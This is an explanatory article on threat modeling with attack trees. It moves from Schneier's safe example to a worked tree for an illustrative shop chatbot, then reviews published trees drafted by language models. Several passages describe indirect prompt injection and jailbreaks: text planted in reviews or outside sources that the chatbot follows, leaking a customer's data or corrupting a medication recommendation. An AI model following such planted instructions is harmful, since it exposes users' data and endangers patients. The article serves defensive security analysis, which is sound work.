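# Attack trees for large language model chatbots, with cost and time estimates

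## What an attack tree is

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is at the top, and beneath it are the steps that would achieve it. The analyst divides each step into the smaller steps that would achieve it, and stops when dividing them further would not be useful. If the analyst also estimates how much each of the smallest steps would cost the attacker, or how long it would take, simple arithmetic gives the cheapest or fastest attack on the whole system.

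Security engineers have drawn attack trees for voting systems, vehicle communications and industrial control systems, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than thirty related methods. The method also applies to chatbots that run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce an answer piece by piece. Some steps in an attack on a chatbot behave quite differently from the steps in older trees, and a simple mechanical example makes the difference easier to see.

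### Schneier's safe

The classic example comes from *Attack Trees*, a magazine article by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999). The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening a safe. The root is also called the top event, a term from fault-tree analysis, an older engineering method. The attacker could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange a faulty installation that makes the safe easy to open later. Since any one of these four steps is enough, the top event is an OR node.

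Learning the combination is also an OR node. The attacker can find the combination written down or get it from someone who knows it, through bribery, blackmail, threats or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is an AND node, which means that all of its children are needed. The attacker has to listen to a conversation and get someone to say the combination during it. The analyst attaches the estimates to the leaves, which are the steps that are not broken down further, such as cutting the safe open.

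Schneier's simplest version of the tree marks each leaf "possible" or "impossible" instead of giving it a price. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. With his sample marks, the only two possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing someone for the combination.

Prices give a more detailed answer. Schneier (1998) put a price on every leaf of the attack tree for the same safe in *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a patent he filed in 1996. He offers the prices only as examples for an imaginary safe.

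| Node (each dash is one level down) | Kind | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Open the safe | top event, OR | $10,000 |
| – Learn the combination | OR | $20,000 |
| – – Find it written down | leaf | $75,000 |
| – – Get it from someone who knows it | OR | $20,000 |
| – – – Bribe that person | leaf | $60,000 |
| – – – Blackmail that person | leaf | $100,000 |
| – – – Threaten that person | leaf | $20,000 |
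| – – – Eavesdrop | AND | $60,000 |
| – – – – Listen to the conversation | leaf | $20,000 |
| – – – – Get someone to say the combination | leaf | $40,000 |
| – Pick the lock | leaf | $30,000 |
| – Cut the safe open | leaf | $10,000 |
| – Have the safe installed badly | leaf | $100,000 |

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. Eavesdropping requires both of its children, so it costs $20,000 plus $40,000, or $60,000. One level higher, the attacker can choose between bribery, blackmail, threats and eavesdropping, so the OR node takes the lowest cost, $20,000 for threats. Learning the combination also costs $20,000, because the alternative, finding it written down, costs $75,000. At the root, cutting the safe open is the cheapest option, at $10,000. The 1999 article reverses the costs of bribery and threats, with bribery at $20,000 and threats at $60,000. This doesn't change the cost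 of any parent node, because one of the two still costs $20,000.

Both rules depend on assumptions about the attacker. Analysts who take the cheapest child at an OR node assume that the attacker knows the options and can choose freely among them. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, point out that the diagram does not record this assumption. In their example, analysts working with probabilities take the highest value at an OR node because they expect the attacker to choose the step most likely to work. Adding the costs at an AND node means assuming that the attacker pays for each step separately, so a leaf shared by two branches needs more care.

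An attack path is a set of leaves that together achieve the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The tree for the safe has nine leaves and eight attack paths. Seven paths consist of a single leaf, and the eighth is the pair of leaves under eavesdropping. An attacker who bribes the owner and also cuts the safe open succeeds, but either step would have been enough alone, so the combination is not a path. Oliveira and colleagues call an attack path a "minimal attack".

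Schneier then argues that if the contents of the safe are worth only $100,000, its owner need only worry about attacks that cost less. At the prices in the table, this rules out blackmail and the faulty installation, which cost exactly $100,000 each, and leaves six of the eight paths. The cut-off works for attackers who want a profit, but less well for those who want revenge or publicity and will spend more than the contents are worth. It also has to apply to whole paths. Two steps that cost $90,000 and $50,000 are each under the limit, but an attack that needs both costs $140,000 and exceeds it.

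The safe example also shows the effect of a countermeasure. If the attacker has no special equipment, cutting, lock-picking and eavesdropping are ruled out, and the cheapest remaining attack in the 1999 version is bribery, at $20,000. Schneier imagines that the owner gives a raise to the person who knows the combination, so that a successful bribe would cost $80,000. The attacker would then turn to threats, which cost $60,000. Adding $60,000 to the cost of one leaf therefore adds $40,000 at the root. The raise would not increase the cost for an attacker who owns a cutting torch, as long as cutting remains the cheapest attack.

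The cost at the root also depends on how complete the tree is. In the patent, Schneier allows leaves labeled "unknown attack", but only under OR nodes. An analyst who has spent little time looking for attacks should give such a leaf a low cost, and one who has searched thoroughly should give it a high cost. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, so a forgotten attack can lower the cost at the root only if it is cheaper than all the listed ones. Even with correct costs on the leaves, the figure at the root is therefore only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, since the analyst may have missed a cheaper one.

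A plain AND node does not specify the order in which the attacker completes its children, though the order often matters. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) describes a file server on which an attacker must gain an ordinary user's rights before exploiting a flaw that leads to full control. A second route requires exploiting two flaws, in either order. The paper represents the first route with a sequential AND, a node that the attacker achieves if and only if all its children succeed in the given order. The order makes no difference when costs are added up, but it affects time, because two accomplices can work on the children of a plain AND at the same time, while each child of a sequential AND has to wait for the one before it. In Schneier's safe example, the eavesdropper must be listening before anyone speaks the combination, but the plain AND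 does not record this order.

### From fault trees to sets of attacks

Attack trees were preceded by fault trees, which Kordy and colleagues date to 1961 and trace to the study of safety and reliability. The top event of a fault tree is an accident or a breakdown, the leaves are typically failures of single components, and the same AND and OR nodes connect them. In 1991 Jonathan Weiss applied the idea to deliberate attacks under the name "threat logic trees", which Kordy and colleagues consider the first graphical technique for modelling attacks. The top event in his example was gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX computer, with branches for reaching the system console and obtaining the administrator's password. Weiss also gave a first, simple procedure for calculating values from the leaves up to the root.

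Edward Amoroso described very similar "threat trees" in a 1994 textbook. According to Kordy and colleagues, the name "attack trees" first appeared in a September 1998 workshop paper, *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, by Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, including Schneier. Schneier had already used the term in a patent filed almost two years earlier, but the patent was not granted until December 1998. A working group sponsored by the United States National Security Agency did the research behind the workshop paper. *Attack Tree Origins*, a web page by the attack-tree software company Amenaza, gives this as a reason why nobody can date the invention exactly, and suggests the late 1980s or early 1990s. Schneier's talks and his 1999 article then brought the method to a wide audience.

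Attack trees are drawn much like fault trees but read differently. Components fail by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the weak point. Schneier remarks in the patent that the safety of a system is its security with entropy as the attacker. In a fault tree, every child of an OR node adds to the danger because any of them may happen, but in an attack tree with costs, the node's cost is that of its cheapest child.

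*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) gave a formal definition that settled two questions Schneier had left open: when two differently drawn trees describe the same attacks, and for which measures his arithmetic is valid. Under this definition, a tree represents a set of attacks. Each attack is a collection of leaves that the attacker has to carry out, and a leaf counts twice if the attacker has to carry it out twice. The paper's example is a tree for getting a free lunch. One branch is to order a meal and leave without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running. This branch contributes two of the tree's six attacks: ordering plus the window, and ordering plus running. The levels between root and leaves help the analyst think but are not part of the tree's meaning, so two trees with the same set of attacks are equivalent however different they look.

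The value at the root then follows from three things: the values on the leaves, a rule for combining the children of an OR node, and a rule for combining the children of an AND node. For the cheapest attack the rules are minimum and sum. For the lowest skill that suffices they are minimum and maximum, since an attacker who must complete several steps needs the skill that the hardest one demands. Mauw and Oostdijk show that working upwards node by node gives the same result as listing every attack and comparing them, provided that the two rules meet certain conditions. The order and grouping of the children must make no difference, and the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule. For costs, this last condition reads

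a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c).

For any three prices *a*, *b* and *c*, paying *a* plus the cheaper of *b* and *c* costs the same as paying the smaller of *a* + *b* and *a* + *c*.

Some reasonable-looking measures fail the test. Mauw and Oostdijk give the example of the cost of defending against every attack. A defender has to stop each alternative, so an OR node adds the costs. Blocking the cheapest part of a combined attack stops it, so an AND node takes the minimum. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker needs step A, which costs $3 to block, and also either B or C, which cost $2 each to block. Working up the tree gives the smaller of $3 and $4, which is $3. Listing the two attacks, A with B and A with C, and adding the cheapest defence for each gives $4. Both calculations cover the same attacks, so the result depends on how the analyst draws the tree.

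Oliveira and colleagues report that most research on measures for attack trees still follows Mauw and Oostdijk, although the literature contains several incompatible definitions of an attack. They also find that analysts disagree about whether a node is a goal, an event, an action or sometimes just an object. In one published tree for an industrial control system, they found nodes that read only "Database" and "Workstation". An analyst can't estimate the cost or time of a step labelled only "Database", because the label doesn't name an action, such as copying the database.

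### The parts of a chatbot that an attacker can reach

Several pieces of software and text produce each of a chatbot's answers. One hypothetical example is an online shop's chatbot that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and can start a refund.

The language model writes the answers. A shop would usually rent it from a provider rather than train one. Before the customer's first message, the model receives a system prompt, which contains the shop's hidden instructions on tone, refund rules and subjects to avoid. For many questions, a search program also fetches passages from help pages, product descriptions or customer reviews and adds these retrieved documents to the model's input. If the chatbot has a memory, the input may also include notes from earlier conversations with the same customer.

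Tools let the chatbot act. When the model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out by looking up the order or starting the refund. Filters, which are often smaller models, check incoming messages and outgoing answers and block anything they classify as harmful. User accounts determine whose orders the chatbot may show and who may receive a refund.

An outsider can reach these parts in different ways. Anyone who can open the chat window can write to the model and test the filters. Outsiders can't edit the hidden instructions, but the model may reveal them in an answer. They can attack retrieved documents wherever strangers can add text, such as in product reviews. An attacker normally reaches the tools through the model, the memory through an earlier conversation, and the accounts through a stolen password or a false registration.

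These routes are related because the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a stranger's review all reach the model as text. A model may have learned to give some of that text priority, but unlike conventional software, it has no strict boundary between commands and material to read. Most discussions of chatbot security include two kinds of attack that exploit how a model responds to text.

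Prompt injection is text that makes a chatbot follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It is direct if the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect if the text is in material that the chatbot reads, such as a review or an e-mail.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. It is universal if the same input or pattern works across many different requests.

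In a tree these are usually steps toward something else. A thief wants the refund or the customer's address, and a successful injection is one way to get it, though not necessarily the cheapest. Schneier's tree for PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, showed that recording the victim's keystrokes was far easier than breaking the encryption, even though people worried about the length of its keys. The cheapest attack path at the shop may likewise use a customer's reused password rather than any weakness in the model.

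Where a path does run through the model, its leaves differ from picking a lock in two ways that affect any estimate. First, the outcome depends on chance. A language model normally draws each next piece of text at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same input may succeed once and fail the next time. If an input works once in twenty attempts, repeating it is tedious for a person typing each attempt but easy for a program that can send hundreds. Schneier's mark of "possible" or "impossible" is hard to assign to such a leaf, because one failed test does not prove the step impossible. The estimate needs a success rate as well as a price per attempt.

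The other difference is how quickly the target can change. A lock stays the same until its owner replaces it, but a provider can change the model or its filters overnight, without any action by the shop. An input that worked yesterday may then fail, or the reverse. Schneier expected the values on a tree to change over the years, as attacks became easier and analysts better informed, but a chatbot's values can change within a day. An estimate for one of these leaves should therefore include the test date and the model version.

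## Choosing the top event and breaking it into attack paths

An analyst starts with the top event because it determines which steps belong in the tree and when an attack counts as a success. If the top event is vague, both remain unclear, even if the estimates on the leaves are careful.

### Wording the top event

"The chatbot is jailbroken" is a poor top event. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to write a rude poem about the shop. Two analysts could disagree about whether this is a jailbreak, and therefore about whether the attack succeeded. The poem also does little damage, so the shop would learn almost nothing about the danger to its customers from the price of the cheapest jailbreak. The tree would also leave out a thief who logs in with a stolen password, because that attack doesn't need a jailbreak.

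It is better to name a harm to someone. The online shop from the previous section serves as the running example from here on, and everything about it is illustrative. Its top event is:

*An outsider obtains a named customer's address and order history through the shop's chatbot, within 30 days of starting.*

The asset is one customer's address and order history. To check whether an attack has obtained it, testers create a fake customer with a known address and orders, and compare whatever the chatbot reveals with that record. They need the comparison because a language model can make up a plausible address, which doesn't count as a success.

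The words "outsider" and "within 30 days" answer two questions that Schneier raises at the start of his 1999 article: secure from whom, and for how long? The time limit matters more for a chatbot than for a safe. If an input gets past the safeguards once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. With unlimited time, almost any attack with some chance of working will eventually succeed, so the top event no longer distinguishes a well-protected chatbot from a badly protected one.

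Some analysts put a component at the root instead of a goal. Adam Shostack's textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014) describes both approaches and recommends using an attacker's goal or a high-impact action as the root. If the root were the shop's order look-up tool, its children would be the things that can go wrong with the tool. This is a reasonable way to look for faults, but it doesn't define a single successful outcome for which the analyst can estimate the attacker's cost.

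The top event also needs a starting point. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, observe that short node names usually omit the attacker's starting situation, so they write each goal as a pair of states, one before the attack and one after. In their example, an attacker wants to reach a safe in the second room of a building without being caught on camera. Before the attack, he is outside without keys, both doors are locked and the camera is on. Afterwards, he is in the second room and the camera has not detected him. The analyst doesn't know whether that room's window will be open, so the tree has a branch for each case.

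In the shop example, the attacker starts with the customer's name and e-mail address. He has no account at the shop and doesn't know the customer's password or customer number, which the shop uses to identify accounts. He ends with a correct copy of the customer's address and orders. An attacker who already knew the customer number could skip a step, so that case would need a separate estimate.

Each top event covers one harm, so a fraudulent refund would need its own tree, though some of the leaves might be the same. Shostack warns that an analyst without the right set of roots can miss whole groups of attacks.

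### Marking the system boundary

The next decision is which parts of the system the tree covers. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of attacks on systems that use language models, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) argue that a security assessment should cover both the model and the software around it.

For the shop, the boundary includes the parts of the chatbot described earlier, except the refund tool. It excludes the model provider's computers, direct attacks on the order database, the shop's employees and the customer's phone or laptop. The excluded attacks may still be likely. For example, someone who picks up the customer's unlocked phone could ask the chatbot for the address. The cost at the root therefore applies only to remote attackers, and the analyst should write this next to the figure.

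Shostack gives a practical reason for drawing a boundary, which is that attack trees tend to produce problems that the people drawing them can't fix. His example is an attacker who rapidly cools a computer's main memory and removes it from the motherboard. The maker of a word processor may see this as an operating system problem, and the maker of the operating system may see it as a hardware problem. A shop that rents its model has much the same difficulty with an intrusion at the provider.

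Some leaves depend on earlier steps that the tree doesn't model. For example, an attacker may buy a stolen login. The shop can estimate the price and the delay without knowing how the seller got the login, so the tree includes the purchase as a leaf and omits the theft.

The phrase "through the shop's chatbot" also limits the top event, and whether to include it is debatable. An attacker with the customer's login could read the same address on the ordinary account page. That would harm the customer just as much, but it would fall outside the top event. The narrow wording suits a shop that wants to examine its chatbot, but a shop that wants to know how safe its customers' addresses are should drop the phrase and accept a larger tree.

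### Breaking the goal down

To find the children of a node, the analyst can ask "how would I do that?", and then ask it again for each answer. ASIS International's *seeing the risk through the trees* (2006) recommends this question. It works best when the first level already has some structure. Shostack offers several structures, one of which divides attacks on a system into gaining physical access, subverting software and subverting a person. At the shop, an attacker could subvert a person by tricking the customer out of a password. They could subvert software by making the chatbot look up the wrong account, or by planting instructions in something it reads. Gaining physical access would mean getting hold of the unlocked phone, which is outside the boundary.

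Published lists supply further candidates. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, has a top-ten list for applications that use language models. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and ATT&CK, an older catalogue for computer systems in general. NIST, the United States standards agency, publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning. Moia and colleagues sort threats by severity and by type of use, including chatbots. Another possible source is *SynAT* (2026), which presents a program that builds attack trees from developers' discussions of security problems, along with a public dataset of 1,354 trees.

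The entries in these lists are mostly techniques, so the analyst has to work out which node of the shop's tree, if any, each one would help to achieve. Direct and indirect prompt injection fit in two different places. Tampering with the model's training data fits nowhere, because the shop rents its model and the customer's current orders come from a database rather than the training data. An attack that only makes the chatbot unavailable belongs under a different top event. A short note on each rejected entry saves the next analyst from repeating the work.

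The result for the illustrative shop is a tree with three main branches and nine leaves.

| Node (each dash is one level down) | Kind |
|---|---|
| Obtain the customer's address and order history through the chatbot | top event, OR |
| – A. Use the customer's login | sequential AND |
| – – Get the login | OR |
| – – – A1. Trick the customer into revealing it | leaf |
| – – – A2. Buy a stolen login | leaf |
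| – – A3. Log in and ask the chatbot | leaf |
| – B. Use the attacker's own account | sequential AND |
| – – Prepare the request | AND |
| – – – B1. Open an account | leaf |
| – – – B2. Learn the customer's number | leaf |
| – – B3. Get the chatbot to look up that number | leaf |
| – C. Use the customer's own session | sequential AND |
| – – C1. Place text where the chatbot will read it during that session | leaf |
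| – – C2. Have the chatbot follow the text | leaf |
| – – C3. Receive the data | leaf |

The tree contains four attack paths. Branch A has two, since the attacker can either trick the customer or buy the login, and must then log in and ask. Branches B and C have one each, and each needs all three of its leaves. In branch B, the attacker can open the account and look for the customer's number in either order or at the same time, but needs both before making the request. In branch C, the order is fixed, and the attacker must also wait for the customer to open the chat. The attack fails if the customer doesn't open it within 30 days.

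Shostack advises beginners to use trees with only OR nodes. This is sensible for collecting threats, because each node is one more thing to worry about. It doesn't work for estimating costs, because an attacker on branch C has to pay for all three leaves, not just the cheapest.

Shostack also shows how easily readers misunderstand a tree written as an outline. In his example, based on published trees for attacks on elections, "attack voting equipment" has two steps beneath it, gathering knowledge and gaining an insider's access. Without further marks, a reader can't tell whether the attacker needs one or both. Adding "and" or "or" at the end of each line helps only a little, because the word could refer to the lines below or to the next step. Putting the node type in a separate column avoids the problem. He also prefers labels that begin with the action, such as "modify file" instead of "attack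 via modifying file".

### When to stop

Any leaf could be broken down further, but it makes sense to stop once someone can estimate the step or test it. Splitting "Open an account" into choosing a user name, entering an e-mail address and clicking a confirmation link would improve neither the cost nor the time estimate. Leaf A2 can be estimated from the market price of stolen logins, although the shop should not buy any to check it. Leaf C2 has no market price, but testers can place a harmless instruction in a copy of the chatbot, run many sessions and count how often the model follows it.

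The analyst should split a leaf when no single estimate fits it. Suppose strangers could place text in either a product review or a seller's product description, but the description required a paid seller's account. C1 would then be two alternatives with different prices, and the analyst should turn it into an OR node. If placing text costs the same in both and the same control would protect them, one leaf is enough.

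Vehicle-security research has a similar rule. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DefenseWeaver, a program that uses a language model to draft attack trees for vehicle parts. Each step is limited to one operation, which makes its feasibility easier to rate. Steps are also scored for detail from 1 to 4. A step that names only the target scores 2, one that also names the technique scores 3, and one that adds a concrete example, such as a known software flaw, scores 4. An estimate of cost and time probably needs at least a 3. "Attack the look-up tool" names only a target, so a tester needs a more specific step to try, such as "get the chatbot to look up another customer's number".

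### Finding missing and wrong branches

O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a handbook on securing servers, says analysts can create attack trees rapidly and easily, but Shostack finds them very hard to create. Both can be right, since drawing a tree takes little time and finding out what is missing from it takes much more. In Shostack's example, an analyst who asks how to open a safe without the combination may or may not think of pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer. Nobody knows in advance how many children a node should have, so an analyst can never be certain that the tree is complete.

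His basic test is to ask of each node whether it could happen in another way. Applying this to leaf B2 gives several ways to learn a customer number. The number might be on a discarded parcel label, or numbers might run in sequence, so that an attacker could guess them. Guessing would probably be cheaper than the other methods, so it could change the cost of the branch.

Uneven branches are another clue that a tree may be incomplete. Shostack examines a diagram of threats to SSL, a protocol for encrypted web connections, in which server configuration has a large subtree and configuration of the user's program has none. The difference may be justified, but the analyst should be able to explain it. In the shop's tree, the login has two alternatives beneath it, while receiving the data in branch C has none. Either there is only one practical way to receive the data, or the analyst hasn't looked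 for others.

A second analyst can help, preferably by drawing a separate tree without seeing the first. The two analysts can then compare their trees. The team behind the election trees collected threats from published research, brainstorming and its own investigations, then tried to arrange them into a tree in a group session with a facilitator. That failed, and individuals did the work instead. Shostack concludes that a tree may need a single author or a very close-knit team.

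For a comparison with the program DefenseWeaver, Yang and colleagues had seven specialists each draw trees for the same six systems. The seventh specialist's trees contained nothing that the other six specialists hadn't already covered. Even so, six analysts may still miss attacks, because when the same specialists later rated DefenseWeaver's trees without knowing where they came from, they found attacks they hadn't expected. People with similar training may run out of new ideas at about the same point, so a second analyst from another field, such as fraud prevention, could contribute more than another specialist in language models.

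Past incidents can suggest branches that nobody thought of. Moia and colleagues mention a case in which problems with open-source software used by ChatGPT exposed active users' names, e-mail addresses, payment addresses and credit card details. The shop's illustrative tree has no branch for an ordinary software fault of this kind because its top event requires the data of one named customer. A fault that reveals the details of whoever happens to be online would not achieve that unless the attacker could choose the victim. A shop worried about leaks in general would need the branch.

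#### Checking that the children achieve the parent

A tree can also include attacks that don't achieve its goal. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) defines a tree as correctly labelled only if the attacks in every subtree achieve the goal at the top of that subtree. An earlier definition required this only for the root goal. The stricter definition suits cost estimates because a defender may want to know the cost of one branch as well as that of the whole tree.

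In Audinot and colleagues' tree for the building with the camera, one node is a plain AND with two children, switching off the camera and reaching the second room. A plain AND doesn't set an order, so an attacker could complete both children by walking past the working camera into the second room and then going back to switch it off, even though the camera would have detected him.

Branch C at the shop has a similar problem. If it ended with the chatbot following the planted text, the address might appear only in the customer's chat window, where the attacker can't see it, so the branch needs leaf C3. In branch A, a password isn't enough if the shop also sends a code to the customer's phone, so "login" has to mean everything needed to get into the account.

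A well-worded branch may still describe an impossible attack. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018), which formalises attack trees in a program for checking mathematical proofs, warns that breaking an attack into steps on paper does not guarantee that the detailed attack is possible whenever the original is, or the reverse. Whether leaf B3 is possible depends on how the shop built its look-up tool. If the tool accepts any customer number the model passes, the attack may work. If it always uses the logged-in account's number, no wording of the request will work, and the whole branch is blocked.

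Shostack would keep a blocked branch in the tree and mark it, for instance with the number of the test that confirmed the block. Later readers can then see that someone considered the attack and can repeat the test after the software changes, which is useful for a chatbot whose tools and model may change often.

### Trees drafted by language models

Much of this work is repetitive, so researchers have long tried to automate it. In 2017 Audinot and colleagues concluded from experience with their own tool that the problem grew too complex to automate fully, and that people would have to do some of the breakdown by hand. Language models have since made it easy to produce a complete draft, but it is harder to tell whether the draft is any good.

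#### ThreatForest

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that drafts attack trees from an application's source code. All five authors work for Amazon Web Services. The program divides the work among several agents, which are language models that each have a set task and access to tools. One agent reads the code and lists the application's services, data flows and login methods. Another describes each threat in a fixed pattern that names an actor, the actor's access, the action and its consequences. Separate agents then draw a tree for each threat in parallel. Later stages match the steps to techniques in ATT&CK, propose countermeasures and estimate probabilities.

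Ordinary software checks the form of the output along the way, for example whether every step has a valid parent, and sends faulty drafts back. These checks don't catch steps that are well formed but make no sense. People can correct the program at three points, all before it draws the trees, so someone still has to review the finished trees.

Leo and colleagues ran the program on seven sample applications, including a chatbot, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. For comparison, they gave the same model the same files and asked a single agent to write everything in one go, which they call the single-call version. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good". For ATT&CK matches, the score is instead the share of matches that the raters accepted.

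| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Quality of threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Acceptable matches to ATT&CK | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Overall quality | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cost of running the models | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Running time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

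ThreatForest cost almost six times as much as the single call and produced nearly three times as many steps. Its trees scored 0.05 higher, a fifth of the distance between "acceptable" and "good". That difference already includes any credit for the additional steps, because coverage of possible attacks was one of the six qualities that made up the tree score. The single call did better on everything else the raters scored, so its overall score was higher. However, the average depth of its trees varied more between applications, from 2.0 to 6.6 levels, compared with 4.6 to 5.5 for ThreatForest.

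The number of steps also overstates the number of attacks. ThreatForest counts preconditions, signs that a defender might notice, and AND and OR nodes as steps. It draws each tree separately, so a compromised account that helps with two goals appears twice. Leo and colleagues use "attack path" for any line from the root to a single leaf, which may be only part of an attack. In Schneier's tree for opening a safe, eavesdropping requires both listening to the conversation and getting someone to say the combination. A path that includes only the listening would not be enough to open the safe.

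For the chatbot, the program wrote twelve threats but only nine trees, with 116 steps in total, the smallest output of the seven applications. The trees scored 0.59, second from the bottom. It is unclear whether larger trees are better. The three applications with the most steps scored between 0.68 and 0.70, but the trees for a travel-booking application had 222 steps and the lowest score, 0.56, and the seven applications differ in much more than tree size. The averages for cost and time exclude ThreatForest's chatbot run, which stalled during the measurement.

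Leo and colleagues follow only one chatbot threat from start to finish, in which an insider with database access copies personal details from stored conversations. The attack is realistic, but it doesn't involve the language model. The shop's tree would exclude it because the attacker isn't an outsider and the data don't come out through the chatbot. ThreatForest might also overlook attacks that do belong in the tree, because source code contains little evidence about how easily customers fall for a trick or what stolen logins cost.

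All the quality scores come from language models. Three models rated each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower the result but not raise it. When a judge from a different model family rated a sample of 56 items, its grade was within one grade of the panel's in 97.6% of the graded judgments, but matched it exactly only about half the time. A difference of 0.05 is small compared with that disagreement. Human experts may confirm or correct the scores later, but the published figures don't depend on their review. Leo and colleagues also didn't separately measure how often the program invented threats or steps that don't apply.

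The low price is still useful. Leo and colleagues compare it with manual sessions, which typically last 90 to 120 minutes, involve several people and often have to be repeated. At $1.33, a shop could run the single-call version several times and compare the drafts with its own tree. People would still have to check the ideas, and checking 240 steps takes longer than checking 87.

#### DefenseWeaver

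The evidence for Yang and colleagues' DefenseWeaver is stronger in one respect, because people rated its trees and tested some of the attacks. It is less relevant to chatbots, though, because the program was built for vehicles. The user draws a model of the system and chooses the top event by supplying a threat scenario, which includes where the attacker enters and which part he wants to reach. Conventional software then finds the possible routes between those two points. One agent writes a small tree for each component on a route, a second joins the small trees and asks for corrections where they don't fit, and a third rates how feasible the attacks are.

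The six test systems were four vehicle components, a drone and a ship's navigation display. The seven specialists rated DefenseWeaver's trees and each other's on a scale from 1 to 4. On average, DefenseWeaver's trees scored higher for novelty (2.73 against 1.33), detail (3.88 against 2.74) and fit with the actual system (3.71 against 2.58). The scores for logic were close (3.62 against 3.43). DefenseWeaver took 0.43 minutes per case, and the specialists took about 36 minutes.

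In Yang and colleagues' detailed results, the program's trees scored lower than the specialists' for avoiding repetition on three of the four vehicle components (3.40 against 3.70 on one of them). This contradicts their statement that the program did at least as well as the specialists in every dimension on all six systems.

The rating scales also favour longer and more detailed trees. A tree earned the top score for novelty if it contained more than three attacks the rater hadn't expected, whether or not they would work. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence from tests on four cars, where they tried attacks from the program's trees and confirmed eleven paths, which the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed. Some of the drafted attacks were therefore real, but we can't tell what share without the number of failed attempts.

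Two of the cars had the same route from the entertainment system through a gateway to the unit that controls the doors, but their gateways had different software and connections. Some specialists treated the two cars as nearly identical and missed an attack that was possible on only one. DefenseWeaver, whose input included details of each component, drew different trees for them. Two shops' chatbots can likewise look the same on a diagram even though only one has a look-up tool that checks which customer is logged in.

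#### Reviewing a draft

The number of steps did not turn out to be a good measure of a tree's quality in either study. Extra steps can uncover an attack that people have missed, but they can also do harm, because errors in a draft carry over into the calculations. *Anticipating Adversary Behavior in DevSecOps Scenarios through Large Language Models* (Marín-Caballero, Betancourt Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to draft attack-defence trees, which add the defender's controls to the attacks. At the end of the procedure, a security analyst checks for irrelevant attacks, controls that don't exist, unconnected nodes and attacks that have little to do with the goal.

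The first two kinds of error bias cost estimates in opposite directions. If an attack that can't work at this shop is placed under an OR node with a low price, it becomes the cheapest option and makes the chatbot look easier to attack than it is. If the model invents a control, a branch looks more expensive or impossible, and the shop may ignore an attack that nothing prevents.

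## Published attack trees for systems built on language models

Researchers have published attack trees for systems that resemble the shop's chatbot, including a hospital assistant and a personal agent that answers its owner's e-mail. They rated how easy or likely the attacks are, rather than how much money or time the attacks would take. A rule for combining ratings that works for skill can give wrong answers for cost, time or probability.

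### A hospital assistant rated from 1 to 5

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) contains attack trees for an assistant that gives medical guidance and uses patients' records. Nagaraja and Bahsi presented the study at a workshop of the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference in December 2025, and a version appeared online in March 2026. The assistant is a hypothetical example of a typical system. It has a web application where users type questions, a platform that holds patient records, outside services such as translation, and a language model. An orchestrator, software that plans the steps of each answer, passes data between them.

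Nagaraja and Bahsi chose three top events: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and cutting off access to the records. The paper covers only the first in detail, with a tree that has five branches: prompt injection, poor handling of chat sessions, errors in the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and intercepting traffic between the user and the web application.

The researchers built the branches from a list of threats to each component that they had compiled in earlier work. For each threat, they recorded what must already be true, what the attacker does, and what harm follows. An indirect prompt injection, for example, is possible if the assistant uses text from an outside source without checking it. The attacker hides an instruction in that source, and the assistant may then recommend a drug that the patient shouldn't take. Recording threats this way shows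 which ones share a weakness. Unchecked outside text also lets an attacker plant false medical information, so one check could hinder both attacks.

The top event was too broad to score, so Nagaraja and Bahsi divided it into four risks. They scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
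| Corrupted medication recommendation | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised medical procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood of an attack depends on how much medical knowledge and technical skill it requires. Where several paths lead to the same risk, the risk takes the likelihood of the most plausible path, which is the same as taking the highest value at an OR node. Prompt injection gets a 4 because it requires little knowledge or skill. Orchestrator errors and model tampering get a 2 or a 3, with the higher value for insiders. A wrong diagnosis therefore has a likelihood of 4. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that if the hospital made prompt injection harder, another path could become the most plausible and the score would change.

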